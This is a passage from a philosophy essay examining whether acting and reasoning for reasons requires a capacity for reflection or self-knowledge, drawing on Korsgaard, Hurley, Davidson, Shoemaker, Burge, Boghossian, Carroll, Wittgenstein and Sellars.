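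Korsgaard recognized the threat of a regress. Her later work, including *Self-Constitution* (2009), relies on constitutive principles, which are standards that belong to an activity because of what the activity is. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house. Someone who thrashes in the pool and gets nowhere is swimming badly, because she is trying to move through the water. Korsgaard thinks that taking the means to one's ends is a constitutive principle of action in general. Nobody needs a further reason to follow it, since anyone who acts is already trying to, however badly.

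One critic has posed a dilemma for her view. If the woman looking for work must recognise that her search accords with the principle, and be moved by that recognition, the regress starts again. If she need not, then a principle can guide her, and she can be active in following it, without reflecting on it. It is then hard to see why she must reflect on ordinary reasons before they can guide her.

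Korsgaard seems to take the second option. She says that a person follows a principle by treating certain things as reasons, not by adding the principle to her deliberation as an extra premise. This also avoids a similar regress about rules. A defender could add that constitutive principles are a special case because nothing more basic could support them. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the general claim that without reflective recognition there is only blind conditioning, and Korsgaard's use of the pencil-sharpener example relied on that claim.

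In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Matthew Silverstein suggests that people can respond to the justifying force of a reason without judging that it is a reason. He argues that this requires a reductive account of reasons, which explains in other terms what it is to be a reason for action. Many philosophers reject such accounts, so anyone who drops Korsgaard's demand that agents recognize their reasons as reasons may have to defend a controversial view about what reasons are.

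### Huckleberry Finn and the judgement he ignored

The objections so far concern whether reflection could be necessary. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, reflection seems to make things worse. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up believing that helping a slave escape robs the owner, and his conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck cannot give Jim away, and says the man is white. Afterwards he condemns himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

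Arpaly argues that Huck fails to betray Jim because he has come to respond to him as a person, not merely because he loses his nerve. On the journey Huck has seen that Jim has hopes, fears and affections much like his own, though he has never concluded that slavery is wrong. The same thing that makes the betrayal wrong therefore stops Huck from committing it. Arpaly concludes that Huck acts for a good moral reason and deserves credit for it, even though he is acting against his own considered judgement.

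The best answer to Arpaly is that Huck was lucky to have the feelings he did. He would then be like the man in Broad's example, who helps someone in distress only because the sight makes him uncomfortable. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how Huck would treat a fugitive he did not like, and the novel can only suggest an answer. One episode favours Arpaly because it looks more like respect than squeamishness. Shortly before the men appear, Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim, sees that he has wronged him, and makes himself apologise.

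Huck can reflect, so he is not a straightforward counterexample to the capacity version of the reflection requirement. But his case challenges the usual explanation of why the capacity matters, which is that a person would drop a method he found unsound. Huck examined what he was doing, found it wrong, and carried on. If a norm against betraying Jim guided him, his capacity for self-criticism gave him no control over it.

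Huck's later reflection does not lead him to approve of what he did. He works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides that in future he will do whatever comes handiest. A defender could say that better reflection would have led him to approve, and that this is enough. But this credits Huck with moral insight that he does not have, and that insight would explain his approval. The defender could instead say that no norm guided Huck, but would then have to explain away his sensitivity to what he owed Jim.

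### Hurley on animals with reasons of their own

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that some animals act for reasons even though they cannot reflect. In *Making sense of animals*, she complains that philosophers overintellectualise the mind by modelling reasons for action on reasons for belief. She accepts for the sake of argument that reasons for belief require full conceptual abilities, by which she means the ability to take a thought apart and reuse its elements in any context, but she thinks reasons for action require less.

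The first of Hurley's two conditions is that the animal must be able to use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends. Her evidence includes work on rats that she takes from Heyes and Dickinson. Rats will keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching it causes the food to be withheld, so they do not seem to approach as a means of getting food. Lever pressing is different, because rats press less once pressing no longer produces food. But when rats have come to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach it less, yet keep pressing the lever for it until they have encountered the sugar again. Hurley concludes that flexibility is not all or nothing.

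An animal may also be flexible in one part of its life and not in another. Hurley imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, infers that A outranks C, and uses this to get what it wants. The same monkey might be unable to make the same kind of inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. It would have reasons in its social life that it could not carry over to foraging. Hurley calls such areas "islands of practical rationality". She does not claim that anyone has observed such a monkey.

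Her second condition is that the animal must be able to make a mistake. A thermostat meets a simple version of the first condition, since it produces different outputs in different circumstances to reach the same temperature. But nothing about the thermostat alone makes it true that it is pursuing one temperature badly rather than another well. Hurley thinks an animal differs in two ways. Its control of its behaviour is more complex, and may include simulating the results of actions it has not taken. Its evolutionary history also gives its capacities functions that they can fail to perform. She believes that together these make real mistakes possible, though she admits she has no knockdown argument. She adds that full conceptual abilities do not obviously explain the possibility of mistakes any better, since philosophers find it just as hard to say what makes it true that a human being is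 following one rule and not another.

Kim Sterelny's *Charting control-space* is a comment on an earlier version of this argument, *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003). Sterelny agrees that animals can fall between full intentional agents and bundles of habits, but doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing the cases in between. If he is right, talk of a rat's reasons may be only a loose description of how the rat controls its behaviour. Hurley can partly answer this with her view that a description of what an agent does, and why, need not match the layout of its brain. We attribute reasons to people without requiring such a match.

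Korsgaard could grant everything Hurley says about purposes and still deny that norms guide the rat. She could point out that the rat stops pressing because the food has stopped, not because it thinks pressing would now be irrational. But the clerk who corrects a digit does not think about rationality either. A more important difference is that he seems to understand that the digit is wrong, whereas the rat may register only that pressing no longer works. Appealing to evolution does not remove this difference, because one could say that evolution merely takes the place of a calculator's makers, whose standard is not the calculator's own. Hurley's best response is that the rat wants the food, so a useless press fails by the rat's own standard, whereas a calculator's wrong display fails only by its makers' standard.

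### Whether an unused capacity makes a difference

The regress argument refutes the demand that agents reflect every time they act for a reason. Huck Finn's case is a further problem for that demand if the reflection has to approve of the act. These objections, at least as they stand, don't refute the version that requires only a capacity to reflect, because it does not require anyone to have deliberated.

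Arpaly and Schroeder think that their regress argument also applies to views on which an act is done for reasons because of its relation to merely possible deliberation. Suppose that the clerk's correction counts as done for a reason only because he could have deliberated and approved of it. Random musing would not be enough, so the possible deliberation must itself be responsive to reasons. If that depends on yet another possible deliberation, and so on, the series never explains why any act in it is done for reasons. This is so even though nobody has to carry out the whole series.

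A defender can avoid this objection by claiming less. The reflection requirement says that a being must have the capacity for self-criticism to act for reasons, and this can be true even if that capacity isn't what makes each of its acts guided. But without the stronger claim, the defender loses the most natural reason for believing the requirement and has to find another.

Another of Frankfurt's arguments can be adapted to further challenge the view that acting for reasons requires the ability to reflect on them. As Greenspan explains, he opposed the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In his examples, someone acts on a decision made for his own reasons, but causes unknown to him would have produced the same act anyway. Suppose the correcting clerk had a device in his head that would shut down any attempt to question his method of carrying.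 He has never tried to question it, so the device has never done anything, and he corrects the digit exactly as he did before. It would be strange if installing the device had stopped arithmetic from guiding him.

The defender can say that the clerk still has the capacity and the device would only prevent him from using it, just as a locked door keeps a woman in a room without taking away her ability to walk. Suppose instead that an injury destroys the capacity but leaves everything else intact, including his understanding of why the digit should be a 2. If that is possible, the capacity version looks false, because his understanding seemed to be what distinguished him from a correcting circuit. The defender should therefore argue that nobody could understand why a digit is wrong while being wholly unable to question his own reasoning. Neither Korsgaard's argument about desires nor Frankfurt's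 hierarchy establishes this claim about what reasoning involves, but Burge's account of critical reasoning is one attempt to defend something close to it.

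## Arguments from belief: whether reasoning requires knowledge of one's own mind

Several philosophers have argued for something like the claim that understanding a mistake requires the ability to question one's own reasoning. This claim is about belief rather than action. An ordinary change of mind helps test their arguments.

The correcting clerk believes that the stationery van came this morning (p), because the porter told him so. He also believes that if the van came, there is paper in the cupboard (if p then q), because the Monday van has brought paper every week for a year. He opens the cupboard and finds no paper (not q). These three claims can't all be true, though any two of them can. If he trusts his eyes, he has to give up one of his two earlier beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. He remembers that the porter often mixes up his days, concludes that the van has not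 come, and telephones the supplier.

The clerk has noticed a conflict, weighed one belief against another and dropped one. He seems to have thought only about a van, a porter and a cupboard. The philosophers disagree about whether he must also have thought about his own beliefs, and if so, when.

### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, thought that the clerk needs the concept of belief before he reaches the cupboard, because nothing can have beliefs without it. Peter Carruthers, in *Animals and Rational Agency*, finds two defences of this view in Davidson's work. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson claims that believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and therefore grasping the difference between true and false belief. In "Rational Animals", he claims that a believer must be capable of surprise, and that surprise involves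 coming to think that one's earlier belief was false. On this account, the clerk's surprise at the bare shelf would involve a thought about his own mind.

Davidson also held that only a creature with language could have the concept of belief, because one acquires that concept by interpreting what other people say. On his view, dogs and babies would therefore have no beliefs.

Carruthers rejects the argument at its first step. He sees no reason why a creature could not treat all its beliefs as certain until conflicting evidence overwhelmed them. The creature would need a mechanism for finding and resolving conflicts, but that mechanism could work without the creature thinking about its beliefs. He also doubts that people acquire the concept of belief by interpreting speech, since they also use the concept to explain silent behaviour and may be born with it.

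Carruthers does not credit every animal that seems clever with beliefs. The female *Sphex* wasp leaves a paralysed cricket outside her burrow while she goes in, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket slightly, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. In Carruthers's view, she lacks the sensitivity to changes in her surroundings that belief requires, which is a much weaker requirement than Davidson's.

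Davidson could answer that changing one's state is not the same as correcting it. A thermometer's reading changes when a room cools, but the thermometer has not corrected a mistake. He could then say that the idea of error distinguishes correction from mere change. But a creature can be in error without having the idea of error, like Blanshard's dog that dropped its bone for the one in the water.

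Young children raise a further difficulty. A one-year-old who sees a ball roll behind a cushion will look for it there, and seems puzzled if it has gone. Yet most children fail the standard test questions about other people's false beliefs until they are about four. If those questions test whether a child has the concept of belief, Davidson has to say that a talkative three-year-old believes nothing. A defender can say that children grasp the concept well before they can answer such questions, but the earlier they grasp it, the less likely it is to depend on language.

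Another of Davidson's arguments concerns how finely beliefs can be distinguished. If a dog's master is Mr Smith, and Mr Smith is the president of the bank, nothing the dog does could show whether it believes that its master is home, that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home. Carruthers replies that the dog has none of these beliefs, because it lacks the concepts. It may believe something like "the one who appears like this is on protectable territory". If so, a dog can represent things in one way rather than another, and have conflicting beliefs, without the words people would use to describe them.

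### Bennett on the general and the past

In *Rationality* (1964), Jonathan Bennett also connected reason with language, but without appealing to thoughts about one's own mind. He used "rationality" for whatever sharply separates human intellect from that of other known species. He began with honeybees and asked what one would have to add to their dances to get rationality. The angle between a bee's dance and the pull of gravity matches the angle between the food and the sun, so a dance can indicate in fine detail where food is. But no dance means that there was food by the river last week, or that food by the river never lasts.

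Bennett answered that rational beings can make general judgements and judgements about the past, and that they need language to express them. A dog that digs at a spot shows that it expects a bone there now, but its digging does not also show that it remembers burying one. A dog that avoids each wasp it meets may simply have a habit of avoiding wasps, without thinking that wasps in general sting. A speaker can state the generalisation or the past event and give either as a reason for a belief about what is in front of him.

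The clerk has to choose between two beliefs that both go beyond what is in front of him. One is about what happened this morning, and the other rests on a generalisation about Mondays. He decides between them using another generalisation, that the porter often mixes up his days. None of these is about the clerk himself, and the error he considers is the porter's. On Bennett's account, a reasoner could weigh evidence with some care, and even assess other people's reliability, while paying no attention to himself.

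A defender of the reflection requirement can point out that someone who can judge that the porter's reports are unreliable seems to have nearly everything he needs to judge that his own memory is unreliable. Any being that has the idea of error and can make general and past-tense judgements might then also have the capacity for self-criticism. That would indirectly support the capacity version, but self-criticism would be a by-product of what makes the clerk a reasoner and would not explain why he is one.

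In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) looked back on his attempts, in this book and a later one, to explain how behaviour supports claims about belief. He called them incomplete and partly wrong, but thought they pointed towards something feasible. He still held that many animals have beliefs and wants. Quine had treated talk of an animal's beliefs as a "dramatic idiom", in which people imagine themselves in the animal's place and speak for it, but Bennett thought such talk could be factual. He also still expected the main difference between humans and other animals to depend on language.

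### Shoemaker's self-blind man

In papers published in 1988 and 1994, Sydney Shoemaker argued that no one could be self-blind. A self-blind person would have beliefs, the concept of belief, normal intelligence and full rationality, but could learn what he believes only as an observer would. For example, a self-blind clerk might notice that he had told three colleagues to expect paper, and infer that he believed the van had come.

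Shoemaker's best-known argument starts from sentences like "The van came, but I don't believe that it did." The sentence could be true, since a van can come without the clerk's hearing about it, but the clerk could not sensibly assert it. A self-blind clerk is as intelligent as anyone else, so he can see this, and he will be ready to say "I believe that the van came" whenever he is ready to say that it came. He can also see why a colleague might want to know what he believes, and he will answer her by considering whether the van came. He therefore uses "I believe" as other people do, without first studying his own behaviour. Shoemaker concludes that nothing is left that would make the clerk self-blind, so the description of him was incoherent.

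The obvious reply is that this clerk only behaves as if he knew his own mind. He has worked out a policy for using the words "I believe" that could produce true sentences without giving him any knowledge of what makes them true. Shoemaker's conclusion is easiest to defend for a functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. If something in the clerk does everything that a belief about his own belief would do, in his private planning as well as his speech, a functionalist will say that he has that belief. Anyone who thinks something is still missing would need to explain what it is and how they know that they have it themselves.

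The policy might also be a way of finding out what one believes. Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* discusses an example from Gareth Evans, in which someone decides whether he believes there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one. She points out that some philosophers think this method gives ordinary empirical knowledge because it is reliable. A clerk who used it would not be self-blind, but he would know his beliefs by a method, and Shoemaker wanted to show more than that.

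Shoemaker also argued from the need to revise beliefs. In a passage that Gertler quotes, he holds that a rational being must be "sensitive to the contents of one's belief-desire system" to update them and remove inconsistencies. The clerk at the cupboard must in some sense be sensitive to the contents of his beliefs, since without a view about the van he would not be surprised. But Carruthers's objection to Davidson also applies here. One belief can displace another without the believer's thinking of either as a belief.

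D. M. Armstrong accepted that purposeful thinking requires awareness of one's current mental state, and explained this awareness as the brain scanning itself. As Gertler notes, Amy Kind has shown that Shoemaker's conclusion is compatible with this explanation, because it does not limit how a rational creature gets its self-knowledge.

However one settles these disputes, Shoemaker's argument concerns only self-blind people, who by definition have the concept of belief. It gives no reason to think that a creature that repairs its beliefs but lacks this concept cannot reason, and that creature is the most important case for the reflection requirement.

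### Burge on critical reasoning

Burge makes a more limited claim, about critical reasoning only. He says that an "appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such" guides this kind of reasoning ("Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge," 1996, quoted in Sorgiovanni, *The Agential Point of View*, 2019). Any reasoner responds to reasons, but a critical reasoner also thinks of them as reasons and can judge whether they are good ones. The clerk does not need to do this to conclude from the empty cupboard that the van has not come. He reasons critically when he asks whether the porter's word was a good enough reason for his belief.

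Gertler sets out Burge's argument roughly as follows:

1. Rational agents have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as fitting their beliefs to their evidence.
2. Satisfying some of these norms requires critical reasoning about one's own attitudes.
3. Nobody can reason critically about their own attitudes unless they can know them non-empirically, which rules out relying only on self-observation.
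4. If rational agents have an obligation to do something, they can do it.
5. So rational agents can know their own attitudes non-empirically.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Suppose the clerk decides that his colleague has no good grounds for thinking the van came. His verdict may be reasonable and still give her no reason to change her mind, because she may have seen the van from the window. If he knew his own beliefs only as he knows hers, he could make the same mistake about himself, reasonably concluding that his belief rested on the porter's word when it rested on something better. Burge thinks critical reasoning cannot allow this, because someone who reasonably judges that her own belief has no good support must immediately have a reason to give it up or look for better support.

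Burge contrasts this with a juror who realises that his evidence against the defendant is weak but still believes the defendant is guilty. The juror has to find a way to get rid of the belief. In Sorgiovanni's version, he might repeatedly imagine the defendant doing what the defendant claims to have been doing at the time. Burge denies that this is critical reasoning, because the juror is managing the belief from outside, much as he might manage someone else's.

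In "Reason and the First Person" (1998), Burge explains that the concept "I" marks which attitudes an evaluation gives a person an immediate reason to keep or change. So the questioning clerk's verdict on the unsigned page gives her an immediate reason to change her habits only once she recognises the page as hers.

Gertler doubts that this requires any special way of knowing one's mind. She describes another juror, whose belief in the defendant's guilt disappears as soon as the juror sees that her evidence is weak. This could happen even if the juror had learned of the belief by observing herself, since what matters is how her reasons affect it. Sorgiovanni replies that an immediate effect is not enough. A juror who knows her beliefs only by observation could reasonably but wrongly think that this belief rests on weak evidence. It might then still be reasonable, from the standpoint of the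 belief under review, to keep it.

The reflection requirement can hold whichever side is right, since both accept that people make judgements that change their own reasoning. The questioning clerk's self-knowledge came from her crossed-out totals, a clearly empirical source, and she still changed how she adds.

More importantly, Burge leaves much reasoning outside his argument. In a passage from the 1998 paper, quoted in Marcus's *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, he says he thinks that many animals have reasons but cannot mark off their own attitudes in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* likewise reports his view that having a reason does not require reflection, and that some animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs. His argument therefore supports the reflection requirement only with the further premise that norms guide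 no one but critical reasoners. Forcehimes (2025), in *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, defends a view of this sort, on which only the effects of critical reasoning can be reasonable or unreasonable. A creature that never reasons critically would then be neither, even if it dropped its beliefs whenever the evidence went against them.

### When a reason loses its support

*Deliberation and the First Person* accepts that reflective control over one's actions presupposes self-consciousness, but denies that people have similar control over their beliefs. It follows Bernard Williams in holding that only practical reasoning needs the first-person concept. For example, when the clerk asks whether the van came, his question is the same one anyone else would ask, but when he decides whether to telephone the supplier, he is deciding what he himself will do.

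Even so, different people have different evidence, and this matters when some of it turns out to be bad. Suppose that before the clerk opens the cupboard, he learns that the porter slept all morning. This takes away his reason for thinking that the van came, but it doesn't show that the van stayed away. Philosophers call such information an undermining defeater. The colleague who saw the van can ignore it, but the clerk can't, because he relied on the porter. To respond correctly, he has to be sensitive to what his own belief rests on, and this is where he seems most likely to need thoughts about himself.

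Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish unreflective from reflective responsiveness to reasons and argue that humans are not the only animals with rational beliefs. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, take up one of their arguments, that animals' ability to respond to undermining defeaters is a reason to think they respond to reasons reflectively. An ape responds to the loss of a reason if, for example, it expects food in a box because the box rattles, then finds that a loose pebble makes the noise and loses interest without looking for the food.

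That need not mean the ape has thought about its reasons. Its expectation may depend on the link between the rattle and the food, and disappear when that link does. The clerk may do no more than this. He can think that a sleeping porter saw nothing, and that perhaps there was no van, without thinking of this as a fact about his own belief. A reasoner can drop a conclusion when its source fails, as long as the conclusion has stayed connected to that source.

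But suppose the clerk has forgotten how he came to believe that the van came, and wonders whether someone told him or he merely assumed it because it was Monday. He has to ask where his own belief came from, because learning more about vans won't tell him. He also has to examine his own thinking if he suspects that he trusts the porter too readily. So in this example he can notice the conflict, weigh the evidence and give up a belief while thinking only about the world, but he can't investigate a forgotten source or a bad habit of his own without thinking about himself.

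### Boyle and the Kantian "I think"

Kantians would object to looking for a point at which self-consciousness enters the clerk's reasoning, because they think it makes a difference to all of that reasoning. Boyle (2005) argues in *Kant and the Significance of Self-Consciousness* that the capacity for self-consciousness is essential to rationality. He takes this to be the point of Kant's remark that a representation the "I think" could not accompany would be nothing to the thinker. Kant allowed that an animal could have sensation, imagination and even anticipation without self-consciousness, but denied that such a being could prescribe rules to itself. This denial is close to the claim attributed to Blanshard.

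Boyle argues that thinking with concepts requires self-consciousness. To think with concepts is to hold information in a form not tied to any particular situation or purpose. The clerk, for example, can use the fact that there is no paper to doubt the porter, excuse a late letter or win a bet. Boyle claims that only a creature that can explicitly reflect on its grounds for judging something true can hold information in this form. He adds that any creature that can reflect on its grounds already has the core of self-consciousness.

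On this view, reason transforms a mind's other powers rather than being added to a mind otherwise like a dog's. The clerk's seeing an empty cupboard therefore differs in kind from a dog's seeing an empty bowl, even when the clerk is not reflecting. If Boyle is right, defenders of the capacity version can explain how an ability the clerk is not using can affect what he is doing, by saying that it helps to make his state the kind of belief it is.

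Marcus argues for a similar conclusion about inference. In one of his examples, Bob is picking eggshell out of a dish for a neighbourhood supper when his boss orders him to fly to Duluth that day. Bob, furious, keeps picking for a minute. He knows enough to see that this is now pointless, but he has not put his beliefs together. Marcus holds that once a thinker has premises together in mind and sees what follows, she cannot keep the premises and refuse the conclusion. He explains having the premises together in mind as being conscious of them as one's own.

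An apparent exception is an author who believes every claim in her book but also reasonably believes that it contains a mistake. Marcus replies that if she held all the claims in mind at once and was struck by their joint truth, she could not reject them.

Marcus thinks that Burge gets the order of explanation wrong. He reads Burge as holding that two beliefs belong to one mind because the thinker is disposed to respond immediately to evaluations of them. But a demon might have implanted dispositions that mirrored logic perfectly in a creature that understood nothing. The example suggests that inference requires understanding, but it doesn't show that the understanding has to be about oneself. One mind must bring together the thoughts about the van, the rule about Mondays and the empty cupboard, but it doesn't follow that the mind must represent these thoughts as its own.

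Marcus answers that to think of something as true is to think of it as correct for anyone to believe, and therefore correct for oneself. This is plausible for people who already have the concept of belief. But he explicitly describes the kind of reasoning humans do, not the intelligence of a border collie. His account does not establish the reflection requirement without a further argument that norms can guide only this kind of reasoning.

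Boyle's argument has a similar weak point. The clerk can reflect on grounds by asking whether an empty cupboard shows that the van did not come, but he appears to be thinking about cupboards and vans rather than his own mind. Boyle could say that the clerk must at least implicitly grasp that he is the one judging. But if every judgement involves such a grasp, it may amount to very little, and certainly to less than the ability to find fault with one's own way of reasoning.

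Melis and Blakey oppose the idea of a difference in kind on different grounds. They argue that rationality about evidence is rooted in what subjects do without reflection, and they cite regress arguments, including Kornblith's, against requiring that a thinker always be able to evaluate her evidence. Bennett saw less conflict between the two views. He thought the difference between kind and degree was itself one of degree, and remarked that tall men differ from short ones only by degree, but there are still tall men.

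Boyle's view implies that no injury could destroy only the clerk's capacity for self-criticism, because his understanding of arithmetic depends on that capacity. If Boyle is wrong, a clerk with this injury could still correct a wrong digit and conclude from an empty cupboard that the van had not come. He could never find out that he trusted the porter too much, and his beliefs would probably get worse over the years, but it is hard to see why that would mean he had never reasoned.

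## Arguments from rule-following: whether a rule must be represented to guide

A clerk who concludes from an empty cupboard that the van has not come is following a rule of logic: given "if p then q" and "not q", conclude "not p". If the rule could guide him only when he had it in mind and saw that it applied, nobody could reason without also thinking about reasoning, and a defender of the reflection requirement would have much of her argument. Two well-known regress arguments suggest that rules cannot always guide people in this way.

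### Carroll's tortoise and Wittgenstein's pupil

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined Achilles trying to make a tortoise accept a simple piece of geometry. The Tortoise has him write three sentences in a notebook:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

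The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. When Achilles asks him to grant C, he does, but he still won't accept Z because he has not granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds D, and then has to add E, which links A, B, C and D to Z. Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and still does not accept Z.

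Z follows from A and B alone, so the additions don't change what follows. The Tortoise's trouble is that he never draws the conclusion. C describes the step from A and B to Z, but once it is in the notebook it is just another premise. Similarly, if the clerk pinned a card with his rule of logic above the desk, he would still have to draw his conclusion from the card, the cupboard and what he knows about the van. The regress shows that accepting a rule as true, however firmly, is different from reasoning by it. It doesn't show that the proof is faulty or that people can't reason.

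Treating the rule as an instruction for the clerk to carry out, rather than as a premise, raises a similar problem, which Ludwig Wittgenstein described in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he says that he is going on in the same way. She can explain what she meant, but he may take her explanation in an unexpected way too. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another. *Rule Following* quotes Wittgenstein's statement of the resulting paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action fits the rule on some interpretation.

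Wittgenstein thought this paradox rested on a misunderstanding. He concluded that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it.

Together with Carroll's regress, this means that at some point a person must go from premises to a conclusion, or from an order to the next number, without consulting a further rule. The regress of deliberation led to a similar conclusion about action. But a person may still represent a rule without consulting it. A cook who has memorized a recipe may depend on her memory of it without calling it to mind. The regresses also leave it unclear how being guided by a rule without consulting it differs from a knee-jerk reflex.

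### Boghossian's taking condition

Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This is quick and takes little effort, but it is still inference. Boghossian contrasts him with a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought prompts the second, but the depressive has not inferred the second from the first.

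Boghossian explains the difference with what he calls the Taking Condition. A person infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The depressive doesn't take his own enjoyment to support any claim about the world's suffering.

This looks like a modest form of the reflection requirement. The reasoner must somehow appreciate that her step is a good one, but she need not think about herself. She can take last night's rain to support a conclusion about the streets without thinking of the rain as something she believes. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) holds that a reasoner also aims to work out what she has reason to believe. That aim concerns the reasoner herself, so this version is closer to requiring self-consciousness.

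Boghossian's main motive is to explain responsibility. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), he argues that we can hold people responsible for how they reason but not for which thoughts occur to them, so reasoning must be something they do. Mark Richard disagrees. He compares a reasoner to a vice-president for quality control, who is responsible for what leaves the assembly line although she builds nothing herself. In his view, a belief may simply turn up in someone's mind, and it is then up to that person whether to keep it.

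Boghossian replies that this makes people responsible for their beliefs, not for the reasoning that produced them. To decide whether to keep a belief, a person also has to ask explicitly whether it follows from anything he has reason to accept. So even on Richard's account, a person's responsibility depends on an ability to reason explicitly when he needs to. This is very close to the capacity version of the reflection requirement, but it is about responsibility. Boghossian grants that transitions sensitive to content may be all that people have in mind when they speak of inference in animals. He leaves them out of his account because he is interested in inferences that someone can answer for. An opponent can accept everything he says about responsibility and still hold that norms guide animals that cannot answer for what they do.

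### Whether the condition survives the regress

The Taking Condition runs into the regress in two places. The man who chose his shoes must first have come to take the rain to support his conclusion. If he inferred from a general principle that it does, he must also have taken the principle to support that claim, and so on. He must then use the thought that the rain supports his conclusion. If he uses it as another premise, he is in the same position as the Tortoise, who accepts C but still does not accept the conclusion.

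Boghossian gives a different answer to each problem. He thinks the most basic takings come from intuition: it simply strikes a person that whenever premises of a certain form are true, the conclusion must be true. To explain how a person uses a taking, he points out that a tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls his strokes without his making an inference at each ball.

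The tennis player example shows that a state with general content can control what someone does without a further inference. But if an intention can do this, a grasp of a rule of reasoning might too, without the reasoner separately appreciating that the rule supports this particular conclusion. The example therefore blocks the regress partly by making this appreciation, the "taking", seem less necessary.

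When they reason quickly, most people are unaware of taking one thing to support another. Boghossian says that they do this tacitly, and compares it to following the rules for operating a phone. A new owner first follows the rules explicitly, then operates the phone while thinking about other things, and tries to recall the rules if something goes wrong. The comparison fits the correcting clerk well, because he learned to carry digits from a teacher. Suppose instead that a child playing hide-and-seek sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she must be hiding behind a different tree. The comparison fits him less well, because nobody taught him the rule he is using. Boghossian guesses that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another at about three or four, but admits that he does not know the empirical literature.

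McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue for abandoning the condition. They distinguish taking one thing to support another from merely treating it as support. A man who knows that his keys are in his bag or his jacket, and finds that they are not in the jacket, looks in the bag. He handles what he knows in a way that would be appropriate only if it supported his conclusion, but he need not have any thought about support. His inference also commits him to the claim that his premises support his conclusion, in the sense that he would be irrational to make the inference while denying or doubting that claim. He can have this commitment without having considered whether the claim is true.

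One argument for the Taking Condition starts from the oddity of the clerk saying, "The van came, so there is paper in the cupboard, but the van's coming is no reason to think so." Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), thinks explaining this oddity is a better test of a theory of inference than the Taking Condition. Boghossian thinks the condition explains it, because the clerk would be denying something he must accept in order to infer. McHugh and Way compare the equally odd remark "The van came, but I have no reason to believe that it did." If we explained the oddity of this second remark by saying that every belief comes with a further belief that there is reason for it, nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. It is enough to say that the clerk is irrational by his own lights, and the same explanation works for his remark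 about the paper.

This seems right, and it removes much of the support for the Taking Condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, adds that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that locating the process below the level of the person does not solve the regress if the condition is kept, but concludes that the condition should be dropped.

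Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest in *Inferential transitions* that inference consists of transitions between mental representations, guided by rules built into the mind's architecture. A thinker whose mind works this way already takes the premises to support the conclusion implicitly, and does so explicitly if he is also disposed to endorse the transition. Their account stops the regress because a thinker doesn't have to consult a rule that is part of how his mind works.

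Boghossian worries about such accounts because a designer could build in any transition. A creature could be built to pass directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof took mathematicians centuries to find. The creature would always be right, but it would have no idea why. Giving it a disposition to endorse the step would not help if that disposition were also merely built in. So although critics of the Taking Condition have good reason to reject it, they still need to say what separates a reasoner from this creature. McHugh and Way accept that something must, but they leave the explanation for another occasion.

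### Sellars on patterns and trainers

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars met a version of the regress in thinking about how children learn to speak. If learning a language is learning to obey rules for using words, a child has to understand the rules, which seems to require already having a language. Yet it would be wrong to say that she just happens to speak as the rules require. Sellars described a middle case, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and extinguished contrary tendencies. Whoever behaves this way doesn't need to intend the pattern.

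Sellars's early example was the honeybee's dance, which Bennett also discussed. Bees make each turn because ancestors that danced in this pattern were more likely to survive. So it is no accident that the turns form a dance, even though no bee has the dance in mind.

With children, the trainers do have the pattern in mind. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the quarter-hour, but it can't obey a rule, so its owner ought to make sure it does. Similarly, a small child ought to call red things red. She can't follow this rule yet, but her parents can train her to speak as it requires. Later she learns to talk about words and mistakes, and she can then apply such rules herself, correcting her own speech and other people's.

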